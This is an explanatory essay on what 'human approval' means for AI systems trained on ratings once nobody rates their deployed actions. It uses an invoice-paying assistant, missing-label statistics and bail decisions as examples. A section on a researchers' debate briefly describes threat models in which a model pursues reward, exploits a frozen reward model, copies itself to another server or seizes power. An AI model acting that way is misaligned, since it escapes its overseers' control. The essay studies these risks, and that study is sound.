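# When human approval is predicted but never observed after an AI system is deployed

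## How human ratings train an AI system, and why they stop at deployment

Many AI systems learn from human ratings. A person scores an answer or action, or picks the better of two, and the developers adjust the system to produce more of what people rate highly. Developers used this kind of training on simulated robots and game-playing programs before they used it on today's chatbots. They usually collect the ratings during training. After deployment, when the system starts working for its real users, nobody rates most of what it does. A claim that it "does what people approve of" is then largely about ratings that do not exist. An action's *counterfactual approval* (a phrase with several competing readings) is the rating it would have received if someone had rated it, and the system can only estimate this by extrapolating from the ratings people did give.

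Suppose a company builds an assistant to pay its invoices. The assistant receives each invoice with the supplier's record and any matching purchase order. It can pay the invoice, hold it, or ask a member of staff. Over one spring, the accounts department scores 10,000 of the assistant's decisions from 0 to 10. The company trains the assistant on those scores, likes the results, and deploys it.

Each score is an *approval rating*, meaning a score or preference that a human gives to a system's action or answer. The recorded score depends on both the invoice and the *rating process*, which consists of the accountants, their instructions, the screen they worked from and the software that stored the result. The influence of the rating process can be large. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from survey research in which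 experts assign occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57 percent of codes. Two experts from the same institute agreed more often, on about 71 or 84 percent depending on the institute, because each institute had its own training and unwritten rules. A model trained on one institute's codes therefore learns to predict how that institute would code an answer.

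### From ratings to a policy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the normal workflow as collecting and labelling training data, training a system, and then deploying it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adds another model to the training step. Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error, so it needs a score for every trial, and there are far too many trials for people to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second network on human judgements and used it to score the trials. This network is an *approval predictor*, a model that estimates the rating of a new action from past ratings, and in RLHF it is usually called the reward model. The network whose behaviour it scores is the *policy*, which takes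 whatever the system observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.

Their experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and three processes ran side by side. The policy acted, and a standard algorithm changed its weights (the numbers inside the network) to raise the predicted reward. Software cut pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the resulting behaviour and showed them to a person, who picked the better one, declared a tie or declined to compare. Meanwhile the predictor's weights moved to fit all the choices so far. An old formula for ranking things from pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices. If $\hat r(a)$ is the predicted score of option $a$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

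$$\hat P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{\hat r(a)}}{e^{\hat r(a)}+e^{\hat r(b)}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1 the first option wins with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people really made. (Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one time in ten the person answers at random, since people slip even on easy pairs.)

Adding 100 to both scores does not change the probability. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, and a predictor trained on them can give a high score to an action that nobody would find acceptable, if the alternatives were worse. The accountants' marks out of 10 do record a level of approval, and a predictor can learn it by ordinary regression, which reduces the gap between its estimates and the marks.

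People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to the language model GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, whose method OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. The model first learned to imitate answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the language model to get higher scores.

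Predicted ratings therefore replace human ratings during training, before the system is deployed. But during training, developers can still collect more human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can alternate between the second step, training the reward model, and the third, training the policy against it, with new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains that an agent trained against a frozen reward model learns to exploit it, and that without new feedback nobody can correct the loopholes it finds.

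A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about, and in the invoice case there are two, one on top of the other. The company wants the right suppliers to get the right sums. The accountants' scores stand in for that, and the predicted scores stand in for the accountants' scores. Nathan Lambert, in his RLHF Book, whose print edition came out in July 2026, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives the usual precaution, which is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point:

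$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lambert also notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Leading models go through many rounds of training, some on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without any human opinion.

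### Two ways to build the assistant

The 10,000 ratings can go into the invoice assistant by either of two routes, and the word "approval" means something different in each.

In one design, the approval predictor is part of the deployed product. When an invoice arrives, the assistant lists the possible actions, and the predictor estimates the rating the accounts department would give each one, for example 8.1 for paying, 6.4 for asking and 3.0 for holding. The assistant takes the action with the highest estimate, so it pays the invoice. It uses the predictor again for every later invoice.

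The other design uses the ratings only in training and ships only the policy, which takes in an invoice and outputs an action. The software has no separate module that estimates anyone's approval, so the ratings affect its actions only through the weights they helped set during training. This is the usual design for chatbots. Lambert writes that a reward model can score any text at the time of use, but that the model produced by reinforcement learning is often the one users get.

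The two designs fail differently. If the predictor overrates payments to suppliers whose contracts have lapsed, the first assistant makes that mistake as soon as such an invoice arrives, and correcting the predictor changes its behaviour from the next invoice on. The second assistant needs another round of training. It can also go wrong when the predictor is right, because training on a score doesn't guarantee that the assistant will pursue it. Leike and colleagues call this the *reward-result gap*, the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour. The gap can open because training stopped too early, or because the agent never explored the cases where the reward model would have corrected it. An engineer can log the first assistant's estimates and look for odd ones, but can only examine the second's behaviour, unless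 someone can read its weights.

### Labels that come late and labels that never come

Either way, the assistant is deployed with what it learned from one spring's invoices. *Distribution shift* is a difference between training and deployment, either in the cases themselves or in how they relate to ratings. Gruber and colleagues define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$, $f^{\text{train}}_{Y,X}\neq f^{\text{deploy}}_{Y,X}$. The joint distribution is the product of $f(x)$ and $f(y\mid x)$, so a change in either factor can shift it. The first factor changes if the company takes on foreign suppliers whose invoices look different. The second changes if the invoices stay the same but the finance director bans payment to any bank account less than a month old, so that a decision that earned a 9 in spring would earn a 2 in autumn.

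A test before release will not catch this. The company could hold back 1,000 of its ratings, check the predictor against them and find close agreement, but that would only show that the predictor matched ratings from that spring. Gruber and colleagues treat testing and deployment separately because randomly splitting one dataset typically gives two parts with the same distribution.

What happens next depends on whether the world supplies the answer. Tomorrow's weather checks today's forecast. A forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days learns each time, within a day, whether it rained. If it rained on forty of them, the fault sits in the record for anyone to see, and nobody had to suspect it beforehand or pay for an inspection. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) gives weather prediction as its example of labels that cost nothing but arrive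 after a significant delay. (A *label* is the correct answer or score that belongs to a case.)

Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, call the wait the *verification latency*, the time at which the label arrives minus the time at which the case arrived, and they treat a label that never comes as one with infinite latency. That is tidy algebra, but it puts two quite different troubles on one scale. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, keep them apart. They describe whether the label of case $k$ is in hand at time $t$ by

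$$O_k(t)=\mathbb{I}[k+\Delta_k\le t]\cdot A_k .$$

The first factor is 0 until the delay $\Delta_k$ has run out and 1 after that. The second, $A_k$, is 1 if anyone or anything ever supplies a label for the case, and 0 otherwise. For a weather forecast, $A_k$ is always 1, so the product becomes 1 once the delay has run out. For a payment that nobody rates, $A_k$ is 0, so the product stays 0 no matter how much time passes.

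Many cases fall in between. A lender finds out months later whether an approved borrower repaid, but never finds out whether the people it turned down would have. Similarly, a supplier will call if the assistant wrongly held its invoice, but may keep quiet if the assistant paid it twice. This feedback is useful, but it is not a rating, and it reveals some kinds of error more often than others.

While a label is pending, Prati and de Faria substitute the model's own probabilities, corrected for over- or under-confidence using the labels that have arrived. This works passably when labels are late, because the real label later replaces the estimate. When labels don't arrive within the monitoring period, they note, the performance figures consist only of "the model's own calibrated belief". For kinds of cases that never get labels, nobody can validate the correction. A dashboard at the company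 that showed an average predicted approval of 8.7 would have the same problem, because it would look just as healthy if the predictor had gone badly wrong. Gomes and colleagues likewise conclude that when all of a system's labels come at the start, nobody can verify its accuracy with confidence while it runs.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a formal model of the absent rater, the *monitored Markov decision process*. Every action earns a reward, but a separate component, the monitor, determines whether the agent observes it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who walks away. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task stays the same because, by assumption, the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If even one reward stays hidden whatever the agent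 does, the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. Many tasks that differ only in the hidden reward would produce the same observations, so the agent could not tell them apart however much experience it had. In their illustration, the agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never get to see, either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. Their algorithm tries for a while to observe the hidden reward, then assumes the worst and takes the gold.

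That agent keeps a separate tally for each situation and action and doesn't use one tally to estimate another. An approval predictor, by contrast, scores an unrated payment by its resemblance to rated ones. This avoids the blanket pessimism of the snake example, but there will be no later labels to check whether the resemblance is a reliable guide.

### Why nobody rates the rest

The most obvious reason is that a deployed system makes too many decisions for people to rate. If a careful rating takes two minutes, the original 10,000 took about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's full-time work, which a company can afford once. If the assistant handles 3,000 invoices a day, rating them all takes 100 hours a day, or more than twelve full-time staff, who might as well process the invoices themselves. Researchers faced the same problem from the start. Christiano and colleagues judged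 direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wanted to cut the feedback by several orders of magnitude.

Delay is another problem. If the assistant must wait for a rating before making a payment, it can work only as fast as its raters, and a rating given afterwards comes too late to stop the payment. Gomes and colleagues write that human experts may respond too slowly to be useful, and that the cases chosen for labelling may be out of date if conditions change in the meantime.

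Privacy is another reason ratings stop at deployment. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a trial interface whose users saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on their data. They used no prompts from customers who ran the models in production, and they removed personal information from the training prompts. These were reasonable precautions, but they meant that businesses that had built the model into their products contributed no cases for rating. Invoices contain bank details and sometimes medical or legal information, so a company may well refuse to show them to an outside rater.

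A company can still rate a few decisions. Christiano describes labelling a small fraction as the usual approach when a task comes up too often to label everything by hand. His own proposal, *counterfactual oversight*, makes that fraction a random sample that the system cannot predict. The great majority of payments would still go unrated, and the assistant would still have to choose each of them based on an estimate of human approval.

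## What it means to say a human would have approved

The invoice assistant has to choose each payment by estimating human approval, but it is not obvious exactly what it is estimating. Christiano describes the general idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, where he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give every option "if he considered it at length", then takes the option with the highest estimate. Christiano calls this behaviour *approval-directed*. A *goal-directed* system instead takes whatever action it expects to lead to the best outcome. At chess, a goal-directed program plays the best move it can find, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, so Arthur's play is limited by the weaker of the two players.

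In Christiano's proposal, Hugh "just participates in a hypothetical rating process", and much of the proposal's appeal comes from this. If Hugh had to rate every decision himself, he could oversee only one slow assistant, but a hypothetical Hugh can oversee any number of fast ones. He can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a millisecond, with powerful computers, a staff of helpers and the benefit of hindsight, and this requires no actual time or resources. But because the rating never happens, nobody can look up what he decided.

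Write $R_p(x,a)$ for the rating that a rating process $p$ gives to action $a$ in case $x$. Arthur's rule is then

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_p(x,a)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over everything Arthur is unsure about. If people do rate an action, $p$ is the process they used. If nobody rates it, someone has to specify $p$, and "Hugh, considering it at length" is only a start. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes that a formal version would need definitions of both "the operator" and "upon reflection", and he thinks the second is a tricky philosophical problem.

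How programmers could specify $p$ depends on what Arthur can understand. If he can answer questions in English, they can ask him how good Hugh would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. They can choose a wiser overseer by editing that question. If Arthur can only handle exact mathematical statements, they have to define approval as the output of an algorithm. Christiano has written such definitions and is "pretty hesitant" about them.

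If Arthur can only learn from examples, nobody writes a definition of approval. Arthur models a quantity labelled "approval", and Hugh can enter its value for any action at any time. Christiano expects a clever enough Arthur to learn that the label refers to whatever Hugh will enter later. Arthur would then act on a prediction of "what Hugh will say in the future, if Hugh says anything at all". Today's approval predictors also learn from examples, and nobody gives feedback on most decisions made after deployment. Christiano would not use this version where the stakes are high, partly because he worries that someone other than Hugh might enter the values.

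### One payment, four ratings

Suppose a supplier that the company has used for years sends an invoice in autumn. The invoice matches a purchase order, but the bank account it lists for payment is twelve days old. Over the summer, the finance director banned payments to accounts less than a month old. Nobody will rate how the assistant handles this invoice, and "the rating it would have received" could mean at least four things.

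"A human would have approved" could refer to the *sampled rating*, the score the decision would have received if the company had picked it for rating and training this week. The accountants now on duty would apply the new ban and give 9 for holding the invoice, 6 for asking a member of staff and 2 for paying.

"A human would have approved" could refer to the *recorded number*, the output of the physical scoring device, which here is the company's rating software. Suppose the company left that software running after the spring, and it stores a 5 for any decision that no accountant opens within a day. That number will exist, but it will be 5 whatever the assistant does, and it expresses nobody's opinion. If an engineer retrained the predictor on the whole database, those 5s would soon outnumber the real ratings.

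A third possibility is the *spring verdict*, which is what the original raters would have said under their original instructions. Those instructions did not mention new bank accounts, so for a matching invoice from a familiar supplier, the raters would have given 9 for paying, 5 for asking and 3 for holding. A predictor that the company trained in spring and never updated estimates this verdict at best.

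Finally, an *informed verdict* comes from someone who knows more or has thought longer. An accountant with a free afternoon rings the supplier on its old number and learns that the account is genuine and that the supplier will stop deliveries unless the company pays by Friday. She would want the assistant to ask the finance director for an exception, so she scores asking 9, paying 6 and holding 2.

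| Reading of the missing rating | Pay | Hold | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled rating | 2 | 9 | 6 | Hold |
| Recorded number | 5 | 5 | 5 | No preference |
| Spring verdict | 9 | 3 | 5 | Pay |
| Informed verdict | 6 | 2 | 9 | Ask |

The scores are invented, but one rule change, one default value and one phone call are enough to produce this much disagreement. In spring, when an accountant rated a payment, her opinion, the number she typed, the number in the database and the number used to train the predictor usually agreed, so nobody had to say which of them "approval" meant.

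In a forum comment, Alex Meinke draws similar distinctions among the things a trained model might track: what the *grader* (the human or automatic system that scores the model's output) wants, what will update the model's weights, and the number stored in a particular memory location. He also considers a model that tracks what a good reward model would reward "if it existed in this context", which is close to the informed verdict.

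### How much the imagined rater should know

Of the four, the informed verdict seems closest to what the company wants, but it is also the vaguest, because it doesn't specify how thoroughly the accountant would have investigated. She could have spent a week on the invoice instead of an afternoon, or hired an investigator.

Christiano argues in the Arbital piece on abstract approval-direction that to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, a person needs to know everything the system knows "and nothing more". Suppose a system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People might work out which one if they reflected for long enough, but the system can't use knowledge it doesn't have. If the imagined raters have at least as much evidence and time as the system, predicting what they will think is as good as predicting where the diamond is. This is also one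 of his reasons for having people approve actions rather than outcomes, because to judge a whole future, which might run for billions of years, people would first have to become far wiser than anyone is now.

Extra knowledge is harmless in the diamond case, but it can do damage when one mistake is much worse than another. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the action that is actually best 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping. He therefore drives across, even though most people would not accept a 1 percent chance of falling into a river to save a few minutes.

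One remedy is for Hugh to rate according to what Arthur knew, giving a high score only if Arthur crosses knowing that the bridge is safe. The other is to make the scores reflect the stakes. If Hugh gave 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for stopping when the bridge was sound, and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, crossing would still have an expected rating of 0.99, but stopping would now have slightly more than 0.995. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. So a designer who chooses the informed verdict must also decide whether the rater judges with hindsight and how the scores reflect the stakes.

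Christiano warns that very long reflection could change what he cares about and so might lead him to a verdict nobody expected. He might lose interest in the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He prefers something like what he would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". Training a system on these verdicts imposes a tighter limit, because people have to do the reflecting to produce the training data. Christiano has in mind people working with existing AI systems for perhaps a week, and he leaves open whether that would inform them well enough.

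### Whether reward means anything outside training

Alignment researchers have argued over a closely related question about *reward*, the score that reinforcement learning trains a system to increase. The argument began with Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She describes a company that trains a powerful model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, and she argues that the likely result is an AI takeover. In her account, the model might care about reward itself, or about something else that led it to earn high reward in training.

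In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running thread on the Alignment Forum, Ngo objected to the emphasis on reward. He expects reward to be a hard goal for a model to learn, because it is abstract and the model doesn't observe it directly while it works. He added that the concept depends on the particular algorithm even within training, and does not apply outside training. If he is right about the latter, there is no such thing as the reward a deployed action would have earned. Whether a model comes to pursue what its grader rewards, which OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, is a separate question.

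Christiano replied that reward during deployment has a meaning if developers train on random samples of deployment. The reward for an episode (one run of a task from start to finish) is then "what would happen if you sampled this episode to train on". He said that developers already do this. He thought there were still many plausible ways to extend the idea if they plainly aren't sampling. One could define the reward by the physical device, by whatever the training algorithm selects for, or by a causal counterfactual. As far as he could tell, pretty much all of these led to the same conclusion.

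Christiano was concerned with whether a very capable model would seize power, and Ngo disputed his argument even on that question. Ngo said that a model whose only goal was to avoid low rewards on the specific computers used in its training might destroy those computers and then stop. Christiano answered that this still counts as grabbing power and doing something bad. But his argument gives little reassurance about ordinary decisions, because the four readings of the invoice case led to different actions even though no takeover was involved.

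Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned the definition. Suppose an AI copies its network and the temporary values of its running computation to another server, and then the original laboratory blows up. The memory register that held the reward no longer exists, and no algorithm is training the AI. Turner asked what the reward for this episode is, and what would have happened if someone had "sampled" it during training.

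Christiano agreed that the generalisation of reward is ambiguous in many situations. But he said it has a clear interpretation for a typical deployment episode, because "we can take counterfactuals over the randomization used to select training data". He did not think this was undermined by cases where the generalisations disagree. Turner explained that he had been asking how widely Christiano meant his claim to apply, and agreed that the question is well defined in some situations, such as training a language model to help with alignment research. Cotra was unpersuaded by Ngo's argument for a more practical reason. She expected developers to keep training their systems after deployment.

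This conclusion seems right, although at least one reading survives the explosion. The explosion rules out the sampled rating, because no draw could now select the episode, and it destroys the recorded number along with the register. But people can still ask what the laboratory's raters would have said about an AI that copied itself to another server, much as they ask what a dead relative would have thought of a wedding. They would have to guess, but the guess would probably be easy.

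More ordinary events would have the same effect as the explosion. If the company handed its accounts to an outside firm and deleted the rating software, the assistant would still pay invoices. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also warns that a system that does pursue reward might start to reflect on its goals, with unpredictable results, because seeking reward "might not make sense in deployment".

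### When the question has an answer

Suppose the company selects one in 200 decisions at random and sends them to the accountants the next morning. At 3,000 invoices a day, that makes 15 ratings, or half an hour's work. The payment to the twelve-day-old account was not selected. If it had been, the same accountants would have rated it using the same instructions and screen, and only the output of a random-number generator would have been different. The rating it would have received is therefore a fact about an existing process, though it may be a range of scores because two accountants can disagree about one invoice. The ratings of the selected decisions are evidence about what that rating would have been.

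This works only if the draw is unrelated to how the decision turned out. If the company rated only the payments that suppliers complained about, "suppose the company had picked this one" would also mean "suppose the supplier had complained", and a payment that draws a complaint is usually a worse payment. (Ngo raised the more awkward case of a model whose own misbehaviour determines whether its episode enters training.)

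The draw that selects cases for human rating must also be able to select the case in question. For InstructGPT, prompts from the trial interface had some chance of reaching the contractors who rated answers, but prompts from production customers had none. Asking how the contractors would have rated an answer to a production prompt therefore means imagining that OpenAI had a different data policy.

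If the company samples no invoices in autumn, it is in the same position for every invoice. Its only rating process ended in spring, so an autumn invoice could not have been part of it. An engineer who wants a counterfactual rating can imagine the invoice arriving in spring, which gives 9 for paying, or imagine the raters working again in autumn and knowing about the new ban, which gives 2. All 10,000 ratings are equally consistent with both. Someone at the company has to choose which rating the predictor should estimate. Otherwise, the assistant will go by the spring rating because its data came from spring.

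Even when decisions are actually sampled and rated, the ratings depend on the designer's judgement, because someone chose the raters and wrote their instructions. In the invoice case, the sampled rating favours holding, and the company would lose its deliveries if it followed that rating. If the company prefers the informed verdict, it can give the accountants an afternoon and a telephone to look into each sampled decision. The rating would then be informed, and it would still be well defined because the company really carries out the process. Fifteen afternoons of work a day would be far too many, so the company would have to sample fewer decisions.

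Christiano does not worry much about small errors in specifying the overseer. He argues in Arbital that if Hugh were apathetic and rated superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and people would quickly notice. That is plausible for a lazy overseer, whose assistant does everything a bit badly, but less reassuring when the overseer is out of date. An assistant that follows the spring verdict handles most invoices well but sends a few payments to accounts that the finance director has forbidden, and nobody is rating those payments. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano proposes that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows.

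## Predicting ratings for kinds of cases nobody has rated

Once the company has settled on a rating process, predicting the ratings it never collected is a standard missing-data problem. Suppose it picks the sampled rating, the one from the accountants now on duty. For simplicity, suppose also that every rating is a yes or a no, recorded as 1 or 0. Let $X$ be the recorded features of a case (the invoice, and what the assistant did with it) and $Y(1)$ the rating the case would get if somebody rated it. Let $S$ be 1 if somebody did rate it and 0 if nobody did. Every case has a $Y(1)$, but the company sees it only where $S=1$ and wants to know it where $S=0$.

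### When rated cases are evidence about unrated ones

The rated cases can stand in for the others under two conditions. Among cases with the same features, selection must be unrelated to the rating,

$$S \perp Y(1)\mid X,$$

and there must be *overlap*, which means that every kind of case that turns up in deployment had some chance of a rating:

$$P(S=1\mid X=x)>0 .$$

If both hold, the approval rate among rated invoices of one kind is also the rate for unrated invoices of that kind. The company can then take each kind's approval rate from its ratings and each kind's share from the deployment log:

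$$E[Y(1)\mid S=0]=\sum_x P(x\mid S=0)\,E[Y(1)\mid x,S=1]=E\left[w(X)\,Y(1)\mid S=1\right],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x\mid S=0)}{P(x\mid S=1)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ is a kind's share of deployment cases divided by its share of rated cases. Without overlap, some kind that occurs in deployment has no rated cases, so the denominator is zero and its weight is undefined.

Suppose the accountants approve 95 percent of the assistant's decisions on routine invoices and 80 percent of its decisions on unusual ones, such as those whose total doesn't match the purchase order. Of the 10,000 spring ratings, 9,500 concern routine invoices and 500 concern unusual ones, so there are 9,025 + 400 = 9,425 approvals and the mean is 94.25 percent. By autumn, 60 percent of invoices are routine and 40 percent are unusual. Dividing each kind's autumn share by its spring share gives a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63,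 for each routine rating and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for each unusual one. The weighted approvals come to 5,700 + 3,200 = 8,900 out of 10,000, so the company estimates, without collecting new ratings, that mean approval has fallen to 89 percent.

The weighted average is less precise. The 500 unusual ratings now supply 40 percent of it, and the 95 percent margin of error grows from about half a point to about 1.4 points. If the spring batch had contained only five unusual invoices, each would have a weight of 800, and one accountant's mistake would move the estimate by eight points. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) describes the same problem in judging a new decision rule from the records of an old one. Analysts weight each record by how much more likely the new rule was than the old one to take the recorded action, and when the two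 rules differ a lot, a few very large weights dominate. Analysts can cap the weights or use a model of the outcome instead, but either method can introduce bias.

A link between selection and the rating does more damage, because more data doesn't help. Gruber and colleagues work out exactly how it distorts what a model learns. In the notation used here,

$$f(y\mid x,S=1)=\frac{P(S=1\mid y,x)}{P(S=1\mid x)}\,f(y\mid x).$$

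Suppose the accountants could skip invoices in spring and tended to skip those that looked problematic. If they had rated every unusual decision, they would have approved 80 percent. But they rated 90 percent of the decisions they would have approved and only half of those they would have rejected, so they rated 82 percent overall. For approvals, the fraction in the formula is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10, so the approval rate among rated decisions is 88 percent. Reweighting uses that 88 percent in the autumn estimate, and collecting another 50,000 ratings the same way would reduce the estimate's uncertainty without correcting the error.

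### Invoices of a kind nobody rated

Suppose the autumn mix is 50 percent routine, 30 percent unusual and 20 percent from a foreign subsidiary that the company bought over the summer. Nobody has rated a decision on a subsidiary invoice. The two familiar kinds contribute 0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 = 71.5 points to the mean. The subsidiary contributes nothing if the accountants would reject every decision and 20 points if they would approve them all. Based on the data alone, mean approval could therefore be anywhere from 71.5 to 91.5 percent. The width of that range equals the share of invoices of the unrated kind, so more ratings of the familiar kinds will not narrow it.

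The approval predictor still produces a number for the subsidiary's invoices, even though nobody has rated invoices of that kind. If it predicts 90 percent approval for them, the mean is 89.5 percent, but the ratings are just as consistent with a mean of 75 percent.

Assumptions can narrow the range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds for lending and bail, where private information may affect both the outcomes and which of them are observed. The bounds tighten as the analyst assumes more about how far the unseen cases can differ from the seen ones. If the finance director is sure that the accountants would approve between 50 and 80 percent of the subsidiary decisions, the company's range shrinks to 81.5–87.5 percent, but this narrower range is justified only if she is right.

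The example also takes the three kinds of invoice as given. A real invoice is a page of text. If $X$ is the whole page, hardly any autumn invoice exactly matches a rated one, so overlap fails almost everywhere. If $X$ is only the label "routine" or "unusual", overlap is easy to get, but "routine" may now cover both current suppliers and suppliers whose contracts have lapsed. If the accountants rated mostly the current ones, selection is related to the rating within the label. Richer features therefore make it more believable that selection is unrelated to the rating, but make overlap harder to achieve. A neural network can handle inputs without an exact match by treating similar inputs alike, which works if it has learned the right kind of similarity.

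In an example from Gruber and colleagues, a photographer trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities, plus some elephants and giraffes from a zoo, and then takes it on safari. The new mix of animals is not a problem in principle, because people would label a given picture the same way in either place, though in practice the classifier may be poor on animals it rarely saw. Zebras are a more serious problem because the training pictures contained none. The company could avoid the same problem with its invoices by giving every deployed decision some chance of being randomly selected for rating.

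### New cases, or new opinions about the same cases

Reweighting accounts for changes in the mix of cases but assumes people would still rate a given case the same way. The finance director's ban on new bank accounts breaks that assumption. If the ban cuts approval of the assistant's routine decisions from 95 to 60 percent, true mean approval at the 60/40 mix is 68 percent, but reweighting the spring ratings still gives 89 percent.

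The company can detect a change in the mix from unrated autumn invoices. It can count how many are unusual, or train a small classifier to tell spring invoices from autumn ones. If the classifier beats chance on invoices left out of its training, the mix has changed. No test of this sort can detect the ban. Two companies, one with the ban and one without, could receive exactly the same invoices in autumn, and any statistic computed from the invoices alone would then be the same at both.

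*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends that engineers monitor the distribution of reward scores, disagreement among verifiers, and answers that get a high reward but little independent support. The score distribution depends only on the answers and the reward model, so it can shift when unfamiliar answers arrive but not when people change their minds. The survey also advises keeping dated versions of the rubrics and prompts that define the reward, which is more useful when a ban changes what people approve of. An engineer who sees that the accountants' instructions changed in July can tell without any statistics that the spring ratings are out of date.

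The company could add "rules in force" to the recorded features. The spring ratings would then no longer be misleading about autumn, but the company would lose overlap, because no spring invoice has the value "ban in force". Gruber and colleagues consider the general version of this method, which is to keep adding whatever affects the label until the relationship between features and label is the same everywhere. They concede that it has little practical value because people rarely know everything that affects the label.

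A theorem from machine learning puts the two kinds of change into one inequality. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider a predictor $h$ that answers yes or no, chosen from a set $\mathcal H$ of possible predictors. If $\varepsilon$ stands for the share of cases it gets wrong, then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h')+\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h')\right].$$

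The company can estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ from spring ratings that it held back. The middle term, half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, measures how much the cases differ for predictors of this type. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in $\mathcal H$, between how often the two disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. The company can estimate it from invoices without ratings, although finding the largest gap is hard for a large neural network. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that any single predictor could have across the two settings. Nobody can estimate it without ratings from deployment.

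Suppose the autumn invoices have exactly the same mix as the spring ones, but the ban reverses the accountants' verdict on one in ten. The company's predictor was wrong on 3 percent of spring cases, and the middle term is zero because the mix is the same. An engineer who looked only at these two terms, which she can measure, would expect an autumn error of 3 percent. But any predictor must be wrong about each reversed case in one season or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.10, and it is exactly 0.10 if some predictor in $\mathcal H$ fits spring perfectly. The bound then allows an autumn error of up to 13 percent. The actual error is between 7 and 13 percent, depending on how many of the spring mistakes were on invoices whose verdict later flipped.

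Whether $\lambda$ is small depends on people's opinions, so similar-looking invoices in the two settings don't show that it is. The bound also concerns average error. A predictor that is rarely wrong can still be badly wrong about a few actions, and a system that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to find them.

### Bail decisions

Researchers know most about missing labels in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether the people it released came back for trial or committed another crime, but never what the people it jailed would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied how to evaluate an algorithm when human decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out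 that a model trained on released defendants estimates $P(Y\mid X,D=1)$, where $D=1$ means that the judge released the person, but the court wants $P(Y\mid X)$.

Suppose young defendants whose families come to the hearing nearly always return for trial, and a judge who notices this releases them and jails the other young defendants. If the court's database doesn't record whether families attended, an algorithm trained on it sees outcomes only for the young defendants who were released, nearly all of whom returned for trial. It learns that young defendants in general are safe to release.

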